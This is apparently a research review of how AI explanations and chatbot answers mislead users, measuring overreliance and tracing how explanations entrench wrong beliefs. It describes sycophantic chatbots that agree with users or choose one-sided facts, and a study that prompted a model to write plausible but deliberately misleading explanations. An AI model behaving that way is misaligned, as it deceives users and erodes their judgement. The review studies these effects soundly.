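# How AI explanations fail their users: entrenched misconceptions, unearned trust and added workload

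## What AI explanations are and how their effects on people are measured

An AI explanation is anything an AI system shows a user as the reason for its answer. Designers add explanations to software that scores loan applications, reads X-rays or answers questions in a chat window, hoping that users will understand the system better and catch its mistakes. In experiments, this has happened only some of the time. Explanations have also strengthened wrong beliefs, led people to accept answers they should have checked, and added mental work when time was short.

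In an experiment reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), participants see a grid of abstract shapes with one panel missing, pick the panel that completes the pattern, and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. They then see the answer of an AI system that they know has been right about 76% of the time, and may switch to it. Finally, they see an explanation and can change their answer once more. In one half of the experiment, the explanation is a written rationale from the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet; in the other, it is an image with the influential regions coloured in. Nothing on the screen confirms whether the AI is right, so participants have to judge that from the puzzle, the AI's answer and the explanation.

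### Kinds of explanation

A feature attribution scores how much each input pushed a prediction up or down. Suppose a bank's model puts the average applicant's chance of default at 12% and one applicant's at 30%. An attribution might divide the 18-point gap into +14 for missed payments, +7 for low income and −3 for ten years in the same job. LIME and SHAP are common methods for computing these scores. LIME makes many small changes to the inputs, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple formula that holds only for inputs close to this applicant's. SHAP adds the inputs one at a time in many orders and averages how much the prediction changes when each is added, which makes the scores sum to the gap.

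A heat map colours the parts of an image or text that most influenced the prediction. For example, it might show a red patch over the lower left lung on an X-ray that a model has labelled as pneumonia. The coloured images in the puzzle experiment came from occlusion sensitivity, a method that covers one region at a time and records how much the model's output changes. Other systems show similar examples, such as three earlier moles and their biopsy results next to a photograph of a mole that looks like them.

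Language models also produce explanations in prose. A narrative explanation is a written argument for an answer ("C is correct, because the passage rules out any exception"). A reasoning trace is the text that a model writes before its final answer, such as two pages of calculations and abandoned attempts followed by a one-line reply about tax. Some products show only a summary of the trace, such as "checked the residency rules, then compared two deductions".

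Any of these explanations can be plausible, meaning that it sounds right to the reader, without being faithful, meaning that it reflects how the system produced its answer. Suppose the bank's model marks an applicant down almost entirely because of her postcode. An explanation that gives her low income as the reason is plausible but unfaithful. The loan officer who reads it will check her payslips, find that her income is low, and never think about the postcode. A faithful explanation would put the postcode first. It would look absurd, which would alert the officer to the problem with the model's decision.

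Users cannot tell from an explanation's wording whether it is faithful. Researchers test faithfulness by changing the inputs and checking whether the answer changes as the explanation implies. Attribution methods compute their scores from the model's behaviour, so the scores are at least loosely tied to that behaviour, but nothing in how a language model writes a narrative forces the text to match the process behind the answer. The quality of an explanation can also differ from the quality of the answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, describes work on AI advice in which a right answer comes with a wrong explanation, or a wrong answer with a right explanation.

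### What explanations should do for the user

The argument for explanations as a safeguard is that a person who can see the reason for an answer can check it against what they know and reject the answer if the reason is bad. This works only if checking the reason takes less effort than doing the task unaided.

The European Union's AI Act rests partly on this expectation. Article 14 of the European Commission's consolidated text requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system can interpret its output correctly, can override it, and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. Article 86 of the same text gives people significantly affected by such a system's decision a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role. The consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), wants those explanations to be good enough for people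 to challenge the decision.

The oversight rules do not yet apply as of late 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It kept the original start date of 2 August 2026 for the right to an explanation under Article 86, but postponed the rules that define which systems count as high-risk. Until those rules apply, it is unclear what anyone can claim under Article 86.

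For the safeguard to work, an explanation has to improve what the user knows about the task or about the AI. In psychology, a mental model is a person's working picture of how something behaves, which the person uses to predict and decide. A loan officer has a mental model of the task (who repays, and why) and another of the AI (where the scoring system does well and where it makes mistakes). An officer who knows that the system does badly with self-employed applicants will know to check those cases more closely, even without being any better at lending. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, make the same distinction using the example of a forensic analyst, who has to ask both "Is this a match?" and "Should I trust this output?" They argue that the two judgements merge once a recommendation is on the screen.

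Explanations can cause that confusion because people can read the same line of text either way. An officer who reads "missed payments: +14" as a fact about the scoring system learns what drives its scores, but one who reads it as a fact about borrowers may form a false belief about what causes default.

### Measuring reliance

Mental models are hard to observe, so most experiments record what people do with the AI's answers. Overreliance means accepting an AI answer that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting one that is right. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, trace this distinction to a 1997 typology by Parasuraman and Riley, who called the two failures misuse and disuse of automation. Ibrahim and colleagues insist that overreliance is a behaviour, so a programmer who accepts generated code with a security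 hole has overrelied, regardless of how they felt about the tool.

| | User accepts the answer | User rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | correct acceptance (rate h) | underreliance (rate 1 − h) |
| AI is wrong | overreliance (rate f) | correct rejection (rate 1 − f) |

For a task with only two possible answers, these rates fix how well the person and the AI do together. Let the AI be right with probability p. When it is right, the final decision is right only if the user accepts, which happens in p·h of all cases. When it is wrong, the user who rejects its answer lands on the only other one, and that happens in (1 − p)(1 − f) of all cases. Hence:

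accuracy of person plus AI = p·h + (1 − p)(1 − f)

This total can be misleading. Suppose an explanation makes users ten percentage points more likely to accept the AI's output, whether it is right or wrong.

| | Answer only | Answer with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (h) | 70% | 80% |
| Wrong answers accepted (f) | 20% | 30% |
| Accuracy if the AI is right 80% of the time | 72% | 78% |
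| Accuracy if the AI is right 40% of the time | 76% | 74% |

Out of 100 answers from the better AI, 80 are right and 20 are wrong. Without the explanation, users accept 56 of the right answers and reject 16 of the wrong ones. With it, they accept 64 and reject 14. Accuracy rises by six points, although users catch two fewer errors. The gap between h and f stays at 50 points, so users are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A banner reading "this system is usually right" might have had the same effect. With the weaker AI, the same change in behaviour lowers accuracy.

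An explanation raises accuracy whenever p times the rise in h exceeds (1 − p) times the rise in f. If the AI is right 80% of the time, acceptance of wrong answers can rise almost four times as much as acceptance of right ones before overall accuracy falls. If it is right 95% of the time, the factor is nineteen. So the better the AI, the more overreliance an accuracy score can hide. The score also counts all errors equally, though a hospital or a court would consider some worse than others.

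Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology, separates two things that accuracy mixes. Sensitivity, d′ = Z(h) − Z(f), measures how well a person tells right answers from wrong ones. The criterion, c = −½[Z(h) + Z(f)], measures how reluctant the person is to accept an answer. Z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. In the invented example, the explanation leaves d′ at 1.37 but lowers c from +0.16 to −0.16. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies this model to people who take advice from an AI. When the AI is more accurate than the person, accepting more of its advice improves the result, and even people who are poor at telling right answers from wrong ones can do well if they accept advice readily.

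Benk and Miller found a related shift in an experiment with 290 people, who saw sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present. Some had help from GPT-4 outputs that were right 70% of the time. People who saw a bare recommendation set their criterion for saying the theme was present 0.19 lower than people without AI, and those who also saw an explanation and cues about uncertainty set it 0.34 lower. Neither sensitivity nor overall accuracy differed significantly between the groups, so measuring only accuracy would have missed the shift. The result is only loosely comparable to the invented example, where the criterion concerns the AI's advice rather than the task itself.

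How often users agree with the AI is even less informative than their accuracy. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right in two cases out of three and users who follow it in two out of three. These users score 100% if they override the one wrong answer, but only 33% if they follow it and override one of the right ones.

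When a task has more than two possible answers, a user who rejects a wrong one must still find the right one. The formula then uses error recovery in place of 1 − f. Error recovery is the share of wrong AI answers that a user replaces with the right one. Cohen and colleagues report both acceptance of right answers and error recovery for an experiment with questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, in which the AI was right 60% of the time. People who saw only the AI's answer accepted 62.5% of the right answers and recovered from 27.5% of the wrong ones, for an accuracy of 48.5%. With an explanation by a language model, they accepted 89.2% and recovered from 47.5%, for an accuracy of 72.5%. Both rates rose, as they should when an explanation really helps.

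An experiment can isolate what an explanation adds only if it has an answer-only condition, a group that sees the AI's answer without an explanation. In a second puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, people without any AI solved 24.6% of the puzzles, and four groups with different kinds of AI support solved between 53.5% and 60.5%. One of those four groups saw only the answer, and none of the four differed significantly from the others. The improvement therefore seems to have come from the answers rather than the explanations, although with only 20 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect of the explanations.

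Users also count as overreliant if they had already settled on the same wrong answer as the AI, even though the AI changed nothing. To avoid this, 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed asked people for their own answer before showing the AI's. Ten of these then computed relative AI reliance, which is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they start out wrong and the AI is right. Relative self-reliance is how often people keep their own answer when they start out right and the AI is wrong. These measures better isolate the AI's influence, but few products make users commit to an answer first, and doing so may itself make people think harder. The participants were also laypeople or crowd workers in 20 of the 22 experiments, often doing tasks they had no particular reason to care about.

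### Why reported trust and satisfaction cannot replace these measures

Asking people to rate their trust in a system or their satisfaction with it is much easier than working out h and f, but the ratings measure attitudes rather than reliance, which is a behaviour. A clerk at the end of a long shift may accept answers from a system they distrust to save time. Ibrahim and colleagues list saving time and reducing workload among the reasons trust and reliance diverge. Even where trust does drive behaviour, researchers cannot tell from a single rating whether users now accept more of the right answers, more of the wrong ones, or both.

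In the puzzle experiment from the beginning of this section, for example, participants solved 37.0% of the puzzles alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after seeing its explanation. Their mean confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer (from 3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 with the explanation, a statistically significant increase. The explanation made them more confident but no more accurate than the answer alone. Only 27 people took part, but other work is consistent with this result. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review, describes an experiment in which people enjoyed searching with a language model more than with a conventional search engine, even when their decisions were less accurate. In another, explanations made answers seem better, reduced the number of follow-up questions and increased reliance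 on wrong answers.

Ratings do sometimes track performance. In the LSAT experiment, people rated the language model's explanations highest for clarity and understanding, and also made the best decisions with them. But no one could have told from the ratings alone whether the explanations had improved decisions or only raised confidence.

Blanchard and colleagues prefer that researchers record what users do before they decide, such as whether they open a source or revise an answer. This comes closer to measuring verification, which means checking an AI answer against evidence other than the AI's own assurance. Researchers need to measure both whether users check and whether they notice errors, because a user can open the right source, miss the discrepancy and accept the wrong answer. They measure the effort of checking separately, usually with workload questionnaires.

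## How explanations strengthen wrong beliefs that users already hold

Most people who use an AI system at work already have opinions about the task. Suppose a loan officer believes that applicants who change jobs often are bad risks, when job changes actually matter very little. The bank's system shows a feature attribution for each applicant. Frequent job changes get a score of +1, which the officer notices and takes as proof because it agrees with that belief. Another score contradicts the officer's view that homeowners always repay, and the officer dismisses it as a software quirk. After a hundred applications, the officer has seen dozens of small confirmations and is more certain about job changes than before.

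Psychologists call this confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to information that fits what one already believes. An answer without an explanation gives people less information to weigh in this way. The officer can see that the system's estimate of 30% differs from their own guess of 20%, but not which of their beliefs accounts for the difference. With an explanation, the officer can compare the system's reasons with their own one by one, which could correct a false belief but can also strengthen one.

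### Laypeople in an investment game

In *Expl(AI)ned*, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) looked for this pattern in two experiments. In the first, 607 laypeople each decided whether to keep 10 units of money or invest them with a borrower. Those who invested ended with 20 units if the borrower repaid and with nothing otherwise. The borrowers were real people who had made their choices in an earlier study, and participants saw ten of each borrower's traits, including competitiveness, patience and agreeableness.

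Participants all made ten decisions alone, then twenty with an AI system's predictions of who would repay, then ten more alone about the same borrowers as in the first stage. In the middle stage, one group saw only the predictions, while the other also saw LIME scores for each trait as coloured bars. Nobody learned how any investment had turned out until the end.

Bauer and colleagues inferred a person's beliefs from how strongly each trait predicted that person's choices. Participants saw no AI in the first or last stage, so if a trait counted for more in the last stage than in the first, the person's mental model of borrowers had probably changed.

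Investors who saw only predictions did not significantly change how they weighted the traits between the first and last stages. Among those who saw LIME scores, the weight on competitiveness rose by 149% and the weight on patience by 59%. They had already treated competitiveness as a bad sign and patience as a good one, and the scores matched those beliefs. They had relied most on agreeableness, but the scores showed that the system hardly used it. They gave it 45% less weight while the scores were on the screen, then went back to their old weighting afterwards.

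| Share of best decisions | Before (no AI) | With AI | After (no AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 60.3% | 63.1% | 62.7% |
| Predictions and LIME scores | 60.7% | 57.5% | 56.5% |

The group with explanations did worse largely because of how its investors treated competitive borrowers. The most competitive borrowers repaid in 77.4% of cases and the others in 79.8%, so competitiveness barely predicted default. Yet when the system predicted that a highly competitive borrower would repay, investors who saw explanations overruled it 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for investors who did not. In the last stage, the group with explanations still invested with these borrowers less often than the other group (44.7% against 54.7%).

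This could happen even if the LIME scores were faithful to the model. The system counted competitiveness against a borrower but weighed it with nine other traits, so it could still predict repayment. Investors saw one long negative bar that matched their suspicion and gave it more weight than the overall prediction, which was right about 69% of the time.

### Property experts and apartment prices

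In the second experiment, Bauer and colleagues measured beliefs directly. They recruited 153 people from the German property industry, with an average of 13.8 years of experience, and asked them to estimate apartment prices per square metre. The apartments differed only in city (Frankfurt or Cologne), whether they had a balcony, and the district's share of Green voters. The experts used sliders to show how many euros each attribute added to or took off the price, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They then priced eight apartments with no aid, with an AI system's predictions, or with predictions and SHAP scores in euros. Afterwards, everyone set the sliders again without help.

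To analyse the changes, Bauer and colleagues treated each final belief as a mixture:

final belief = a × first belief + (1 − a) × explanation

For example, an expert who first valued a balcony at €200, saw a SHAP score of €600 and ended at €300 would have given 75% of the weight to the first belief (a = 0.75) and 25% to the explanation. On average, experts' beliefs about prices moved by €166 without aid, €165 with predictions alone and €299 with explanations, so only the explanations had a noticeable effect.

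Bauer and colleagues then counted an explanation as confirming if it had the same sign as the expert's first belief, and as contradicting if it had the opposite sign. The table shows how much the final belief rose for each additional €100 in the SHAP score.

| Confidence in the first belief | Contradicting explanation | Confirming explanation |
|---|---|---|
| All experts who saw explanations | €30 | €47 |
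| Low (below 4) | €34 | €45 |
| High (4 or 5) | €15 | €45 |

The difference in the low-confidence row is not statistically significant. Confident experts accepted confirming explanations about as readily as unsure experts did, but resisted contradicting ones much more. Contradicting explanations still shifted their beliefs a little, so confirmation bias slowed their learning but did not stop it. The estimates come from only 59 experts and measure how far their beliefs moved, not how certain they felt.

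Bauer and colleagues explain the asymmetry with a distinction from earlier research on mental models. People maintain a model when they fit new information into it and keep or strengthen their existing beliefs. They build a model when the information doesn't fit and they have to revise their beliefs or form new ones. Building takes more effort and is more unpleasant, because it means admitting a mistake. The investors only had to maintain their model to accept the scores for competitiveness, but would have had to rebuild it to give up their belief about agreeableness.

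The changed beliefs also affected a final task without AI help, in which each expert priced one apartment in Chemnitz, a mid-sized city in eastern Germany with a very different housing market. In the SHAP scores for Frankfurt and Cologne, a high share of Green voters had added about €652 per square metre and a low share had removed about €613. Experts who had seen those scores priced a Chemnitz apartment at €6,092 on average in a district with many Green voters and €3,140 in one with few. Among experts who had worked without any aid, the averages were €5,231 and €4,752. The system had no data from Chemnitz, and nothing in the explanations justified applying the pattern there, though doing so did not make the experts' estimates significantly less accurate.

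### First impressions of the system

Users also form beliefs about the AI system itself, often in the first few minutes. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions*, tested how long such beliefs last and whether explanations correct them. They gave students a tool that searched thirty cooking videos for actions such as cutting a carrot. The students used it to check whether kitchen staff were following rules, such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. The tool recognised some things well, such as carrots, and others badly, such as pineapples.

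All 110 students in the analysis checked the same rules. Half began with rules that showed the tool's strengths and half with rules that showed its weaknesses. Some students in each half also saw explanations: the video segments behind each result, the actions the tool had detected, and its confidence in each.

Students who saw the tool's strengths first made significantly more mistakes about the rules, apparently because they trusted the tool too much. Students who saw its weaknesses first made fewer mistakes, but later underestimated how well the tool recognised the things it was good at. All the students eventually saw the same strengths and weaknesses, so what they saw first had anchored their judgement. Explanations did not significantly change the number of mistakes or remove the effect of the order. However, with fewer than 30 students in each of the four groups, the experiment could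 have been too small to detect a modest benefit.

The explanations did make students more confident in predicting what the tool would do, but no more accurate. Nourani and colleagues asked the students to predict whether the tool would match particular video frames to a search. Students were right about 60% of the time with or without explanations, where guessing would give 50%. The increase in confidence was clearest among students who had met the tool's weaknesses first. Those who saw no explanations were justifiably unsure how the tool would behave, while those who saw them were less cautious but predicted no better.

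### Explanations and perceived fairness

A system can ignore gender and still make more mistakes about women than about men, but many people wrongly believe that a system is fair if it does not use information about gender. *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022) tested what happens when an explanation appeals to that belief.

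In one study, 600 laypeople read 14 short biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher. An AI system recommended an answer for each. Six recommendations were wrong, and all six followed a stereotype: the system labelled three women professors as teachers and three men teachers as professors. One group saw highlights on words related to the job, such as "research" and "students", another saw them on words related to gender, such as "she" and "husband", and a third saw no highlights. The recommendations were identical in all three groups.

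Participants who saw job-related words rated the system's fairness at 3.53 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.54 for those who saw gendered words. The rating combined responses to three statements, including that the system's procedures were free of bias. So the same stereotyped mistakes seemed fairer when the explanation did not mention gender. But 3.53 is only mild agreement. Schoeffer and colleagues also did not ask the group without highlights about fairness, so the job-related words may have reassured people, the gendered words may have alarmed them, or both.

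Participants who saw job-related words highlighted corrected fewer of the mistakes about men than those who saw no highlights. Participants who rated the system least fair overruled 52% of its recommendations, and those who rated it most fair overruled 31%, but neither group was better at choosing which ones to overrule. Accuracy stayed between 57% and 59.5% in all groups.

Without highlights, participants wrongly classed female professors as teachers 19.3 percentage points more often than they did male professors. Job-related highlights widened this gap, while gendered highlights reduced it to 9.7 points. But participants who saw gendered highlights mostly exchanged one kind of mistake for another, because they classed more women as professors and more men as teachers regardless of their actual jobs.

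These explanations were faithful. Schoeffer and colleagues trained two simple models, one on job-related words and one on gendered words, and chose biographies on which the two models agreed. The highlights correctly showed that the first model ignored the most gendered words. Participants mistakenly took this as evidence about whether its decisions were fair.

### Chatbots that agree with the user

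The systems in these experiments did not adapt their explanations to the user's opinion, but a chatbot can, because users often state their opinion when they ask a question. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with users even when agreement is unwarranted. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) points out that researchers have measured it in very different ways, from agreement with false claims to support for the user's side in a quarrel.

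Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people. Participants rated their view on a political issue, such as gun control, and their certainty about it before and after talking to a chatbot. In the main conditions, the chatbot had instructions to affirm the participant's view, question it, or talk about cats and dogs instead (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*). Agreeable chatbots made people more certain and their views more extreme, and disagreeable ones did the opposite. People also considered the agreeable chatbots unbiased.

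In the third experiment, Rathje and colleagues had some agreeable chatbots supply facts on the user's side and others only validate the user. The one-sided facts accounted for most of the rise in certainty, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. This suggests that telling a chatbot to flatter less would not be enough if it still chose facts to suit the user.

Agreement also affects how people see their own conduct. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 1,604 people, in which some read about a quarrel and others discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who got agreeable responses became more convinced that they were in the right, and less willing to repair the relationship, than those who got responses that did not take their side.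 In the reading experiment, the comparison chatbot was instructed to be critical but polite, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, so some of the difference may come from criticism that lowered certainty.

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) showed 557 people the numbers 2-4-6 and asked them to find the rule behind the sequence. Most people guess something like "even numbers that go up by two", but the rule was "even numbers". Over three rounds, participants stated a guess, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and received another sequence from a chatbot running GPT-5.1. The sequences served as reasons, because participants used them as evidence to judge their guesses.

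| Sequences from the chatbot | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to break the user's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the user's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions about which to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot, which had no instructions about which sequences to choose, produced about the same results as the one Batista and Griffiths had told to confirm every guess. People became slightly more confident and hardly ever found the rule.

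Batista and Griffiths show that a chatbot can strengthen a wrong belief even in a user with no confirmation bias. With numbers up to 20, only 8 sequences fit the rule "even numbers that go up by two", but 1,000 fit the rule "any three even numbers". If the chatbot picks at random from the sequences that fit the true rule, it has a 1/8 chance of showing 8-10-12 if the narrow rule is true and a 1/1,000 chance if the broad one is. A user who assumes the chatbot picks this way, and starts with no preference between the rules, should be more than 99% sure of the narrow rule after seeing 8-10-12. But if the chatbot chose 8-10-12 because it fits the user's guess, it would have shown a sequence like that under either rule, so the user should learn nothing about which rule is true.

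A user who follows Bayes' rule updates the probability of a hypothesis h after seeing data d using p(h | d) ∝ p(d | h) × p(h). If the data come from the true process, repeated updates favour the hypothesis closest to the truth. But if a chatbot generates data to fit the user's current guess, each user becomes surer of that guess. The average belief in each hypothesis across many users stays where it started, so the group gets no closer to the truth.

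In other tasks, chatbots may do more than confirm what users already think. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people decisions from 30 tasks, including investing, forecasting and sharing money. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic. The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but it still brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. In tasks with a correct answer, accuracy rose by 0.12 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart.

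The more sycophantic chatbot reduced this moderating effect, but it did not push people significantly further apart than deciding alone did, probably because the chatbots still supplied some facts and counterarguments that users had not considered. In the number task, by contrast, the ordinary chatbot rarely gave users an example that contradicted their guess.

Participants who used the ordinary chatbot also became more confident, by 0.12 to 0.14 standard deviations, even though their choices moved away from their initial leaning. Higher confidence after a conversation is therefore weak evidence that the chatbot has entrenched a belief.

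### When it is rational to discount an explanation

People sometimes have good reason to reject an explanation that conflicts with what they know. If an attribution shows that a system treats past bankruptcies as lowering an applicant's risk, a loan officer should suspect the system before giving up a well-supported belief. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) notes that researchers had hoped explanations would prompt this kind of rejection.

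Bauer and colleagues argue that someone who follows Bayes' rule would give an explanation the same weight whether or not it agreed with their earlier belief. That holds if the person knows how reliable the explanations are. If they do not, agreement with solid knowledge is evidence that the explanations are reliable.

Suppose a loan officer is 95% sure that missed payments raise the risk of default. The officer thinks it equally likely that the system's explanations are good (right 90% of the time about whether an input raises or lowers risk) or worthless (right half the time). If the explanation for missed payments agrees with the officer, the probability that the explanations are good rises from 50% to 63%, and if it disagrees, the probability falls to 22%. Next, an explanation indicates that an unfamiliar input raises risk. The officer should be 75% sure of this if the system agreed about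 missed payments, but only 59% sure if it disagreed. It is rational to learn more from a source that has confirmed what one correctly believes. However, an officer who is 95% sure of something false would do the same calculation and end up distrusting a good system.

This argument could explain part of the asymmetry among the property experts, whose confidence may have reflected real knowledge. But it doesn't easily explain why confident experts moved towards confirming explanations as far as unsure experts did. People with firm, well-founded beliefs should normally move less in response to any new evidence.

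In the investment game, the investors could reasonably keep believing that agreeableness mattered, because a score near zero shows that the system hardly used a trait, not that the trait is irrelevant. Their treatment of competitiveness is harder to defend. Both groups expected the system to be right about 71% of the time, which was close to the truth, so lower confidence in its accuracy does not explain why the investors who saw explanations overruled it. By the end, these investors were also making worse decisions than at the start.

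Firm beliefs can make people resist both good and bad explanations. In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues asked 257 medical students in China to estimate the probabilities of possible diagnoses in 15 real cases, before and after seeing GPT-4 advice that was right 73.4% of the time. Only some students saw explanations with the advice. Explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong, a net gain of about two points after weighting by how often the advice was right.

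Most of this effect came from students who were unsure of the diagnosis beforehand. Explained advice raised their accuracy by 13.8 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 14.4 points when it was wrong. Students who were already confident hardly changed their minds, so the explanations neither helped nor harmed them much. Whether their resistance was sensible depends on how they became confident. A doctor who has seen how hundreds of similar cases turned out has good grounds to reject an explanation that contradicts that experience. The investors and property experts had no such feedback during the experiments, so they could not find out which of their beliefs were correct.

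## How people learn wrong ideas from explanations

People new to a task have few beliefs for an explanation to confirm, but they can learn false ones from it. Suppose a beginner photographs an orange mushroom with an identification app. The app identifies it as a chanterelle, which is edible, and gives a reason. In the table below, an explanation counts as right if its claim about mushrooms is true.

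| | Right explanation | Wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** (a chanterelle) | "Chanterelles have blunt ridges under the cap, not thin gills." The beginner learns a useful rule. | "No other mushroom is this orange." The meal goes well, and the beginner learns a false rule. |
| **Wrong answer** (a poisonous jack-o'-lantern) | "Chanterelles have blunt ridges under the cap, not thin gills." The beginner can look under the cap, see thin gills and reject the answer. | "No other mushroom is this orange." The beginner eats the mushroom and finds out by falling ill. |

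A wrong explanation is hardest to notice when the answer is right, because the right answer seems to confirm the explanation too. For example, a mushroom identification app might correctly identify a chanterelle but tell a beginner to recognize it by its orange color. The beginner might later go out without the app and pick a jack-o'-lantern, a poisonous mushroom that is also orange.

Suppose a mushroom identification app names the right species for 95 mushrooms out of 100 but gives false reasons for 20 of those 95. A user who always learns the true species will discover the five wrong identifications but none of the 20 false reasons. Most reliance experiments would miss the false reasons too, because accepting a right answer counts as a success in them regardless of what the user learned from it.

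Even an explanation that accurately describes how a model works can teach a false rule. If a mushroom app identifies chanterelles by their colour, for example, its explanation can teach users that colour is enough to identify them. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, describe such explanations as right about the model but wrong about the task.

### Learning to recognise architectural styles

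Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, tested what people learn from wrong explanations of right answers. They asked 160 people in the United States to tell Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian buildings apart. Participants read a short, accurate description of each style and classified six photographs on their own. They then classified twelve more under one of four conditions (40 people each): no AI, the AI's answers alone, answers with correct explanations, or answers with incorrect explanations. Finally, they classified another six without help and described each style in their own words.

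The answers and explanations came from GPT-4o, and the answers were always right. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024), in a preprint with the same title, published the prompt for the incorrect explanations. It instructed the model to mislead the reader using real elements of the image. For example, an explanation might point to a building's symmetrical windows and describe symmetry as typical of Art Nouveau, when it is typical of Georgian buildings. Participants could not detect the error by looking at the photograph, because the windows were symmetrical. They had to remember the descriptions or click a button to reread them.

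| Support | Accuracy with support | Accuracy afterwards, without AI | Change from first test to last | Score for written descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60.8% | 51.3% | −2.9 points | 57.2% |
| Answers only | 87.9% | 65.4% | +13.8 points | 62.4% |
| Correct explanations | 92.5% | 72.5% | +13.7 points | 60.0% |
| Incorrect explanations | 86.0% | 63.3% | +11.2 points | 54.6% |

While the AI was available, participants shown incorrect explanations were significantly less accurate than those shown correct ones. The AI's answers were always right, so participants lost accuracy only by overruling them. Those shown incorrect explanations did so in 14% of cases, not significantly more than the 12% among participants who saw only answers. Most did not become suspicious despite seeing twelve wrong explanations in a row, and as a group they reported slightly more trust in the AI than the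 answers-only group.

Spitzer and colleagues predicted that incorrect explanations would leave people worse at the task once the AI was gone. The paper's abstract reports impaired "procedural knowledge", meaning the ability to do the task, but the planned statistical tests do not support this. Participants who had seen incorrect explanations did not score significantly lower in the final test than any other group. They scored nine points below participants who had seen correct explanations, but they had also started lower, at about 52% against 59%, and both groups improved by similar amounts. Participants saw twelve correctly labelled photographs, which may have taught them what the styles look like even when the explanations were wrong. However, with 40 people per group and only six photographs in the final test, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

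The written descriptions are better evidence that people learned something false. A language model scored them for correctness on a scale from 0 to 5, and its scores agreed well with those of two human raters. Participants who saw incorrect explanations scored significantly lower than those who saw only answers (54.6% against 62.4%, p = 0.046). Spitzer and colleagues call this a misinformation effect, a term from psychological research in which misleading information changed how people remembered an event.

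This evidence is fairly weak. The group with incorrect explanations did not score significantly below the group with correct explanations or the group without AI, so the result rests on one comparison that only just reached significance. Errors and omissions both lowered the score, so a low score could mean that someone believed something false or wrote very little.

Four sample answers in the preprint show how much participants' descriptions varied. One participant scored 4.33 out of 5 for an answer that closely followed the descriptions given at the start of the experiment, including the fanlights above Georgian doors. Another scored 1.66 after calling Art Nouveau "the most modern of the 3" and Art Deco "very old style". The second participant clearly held false beliefs, but these may not have come from the AI's explanations, because the preprint does not report which kind of support either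 person had.

If the misinformation effect is real, people can learn to make the right decision while misunderstanding why it is right. This could matter when they have to justify a decision to someone else or judge a building that does not resemble the examples. Spitzer and colleagues did not test either situation.

### Expertise and wrong explanations

*The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, an earlier study by Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023), compared people with different levels of expertise. They use "imperfect XAI" (XAI is short for explainable AI) to mean methods whose explanations may not fit the AI's answer, whether or not that answer is right. In their experiment, 136 people identified bird species from photographs, first alone and then with an AI system's answer and explanation. Some participants saw written explanations and others saw similar example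 photographs. Everyone saw both correct and incorrect explanations, and the researchers also varied how assertive the explanations were.

According to Baer and colleagues' summary of the results, incorrect explanations made people, particularly non-experts, less accurate. This would make sense if people check explanations against their own knowledge. An ornithologist knows how males and females of a species differ and where the species lives, so they have a good chance of noticing a false claim about its markings. A beginner can't check the claim, so they have to trust it or ignore it.

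Morrison and colleagues measured people's decisions while they could see the AI's advice, so the experiment does not show whether anyone remembered the false claims later. Baer and colleagues add that incorrect explanations may lower accuracy by changing how much people trust or rely on the AI, without changing what they understand.

### Learning a false rule about the AI

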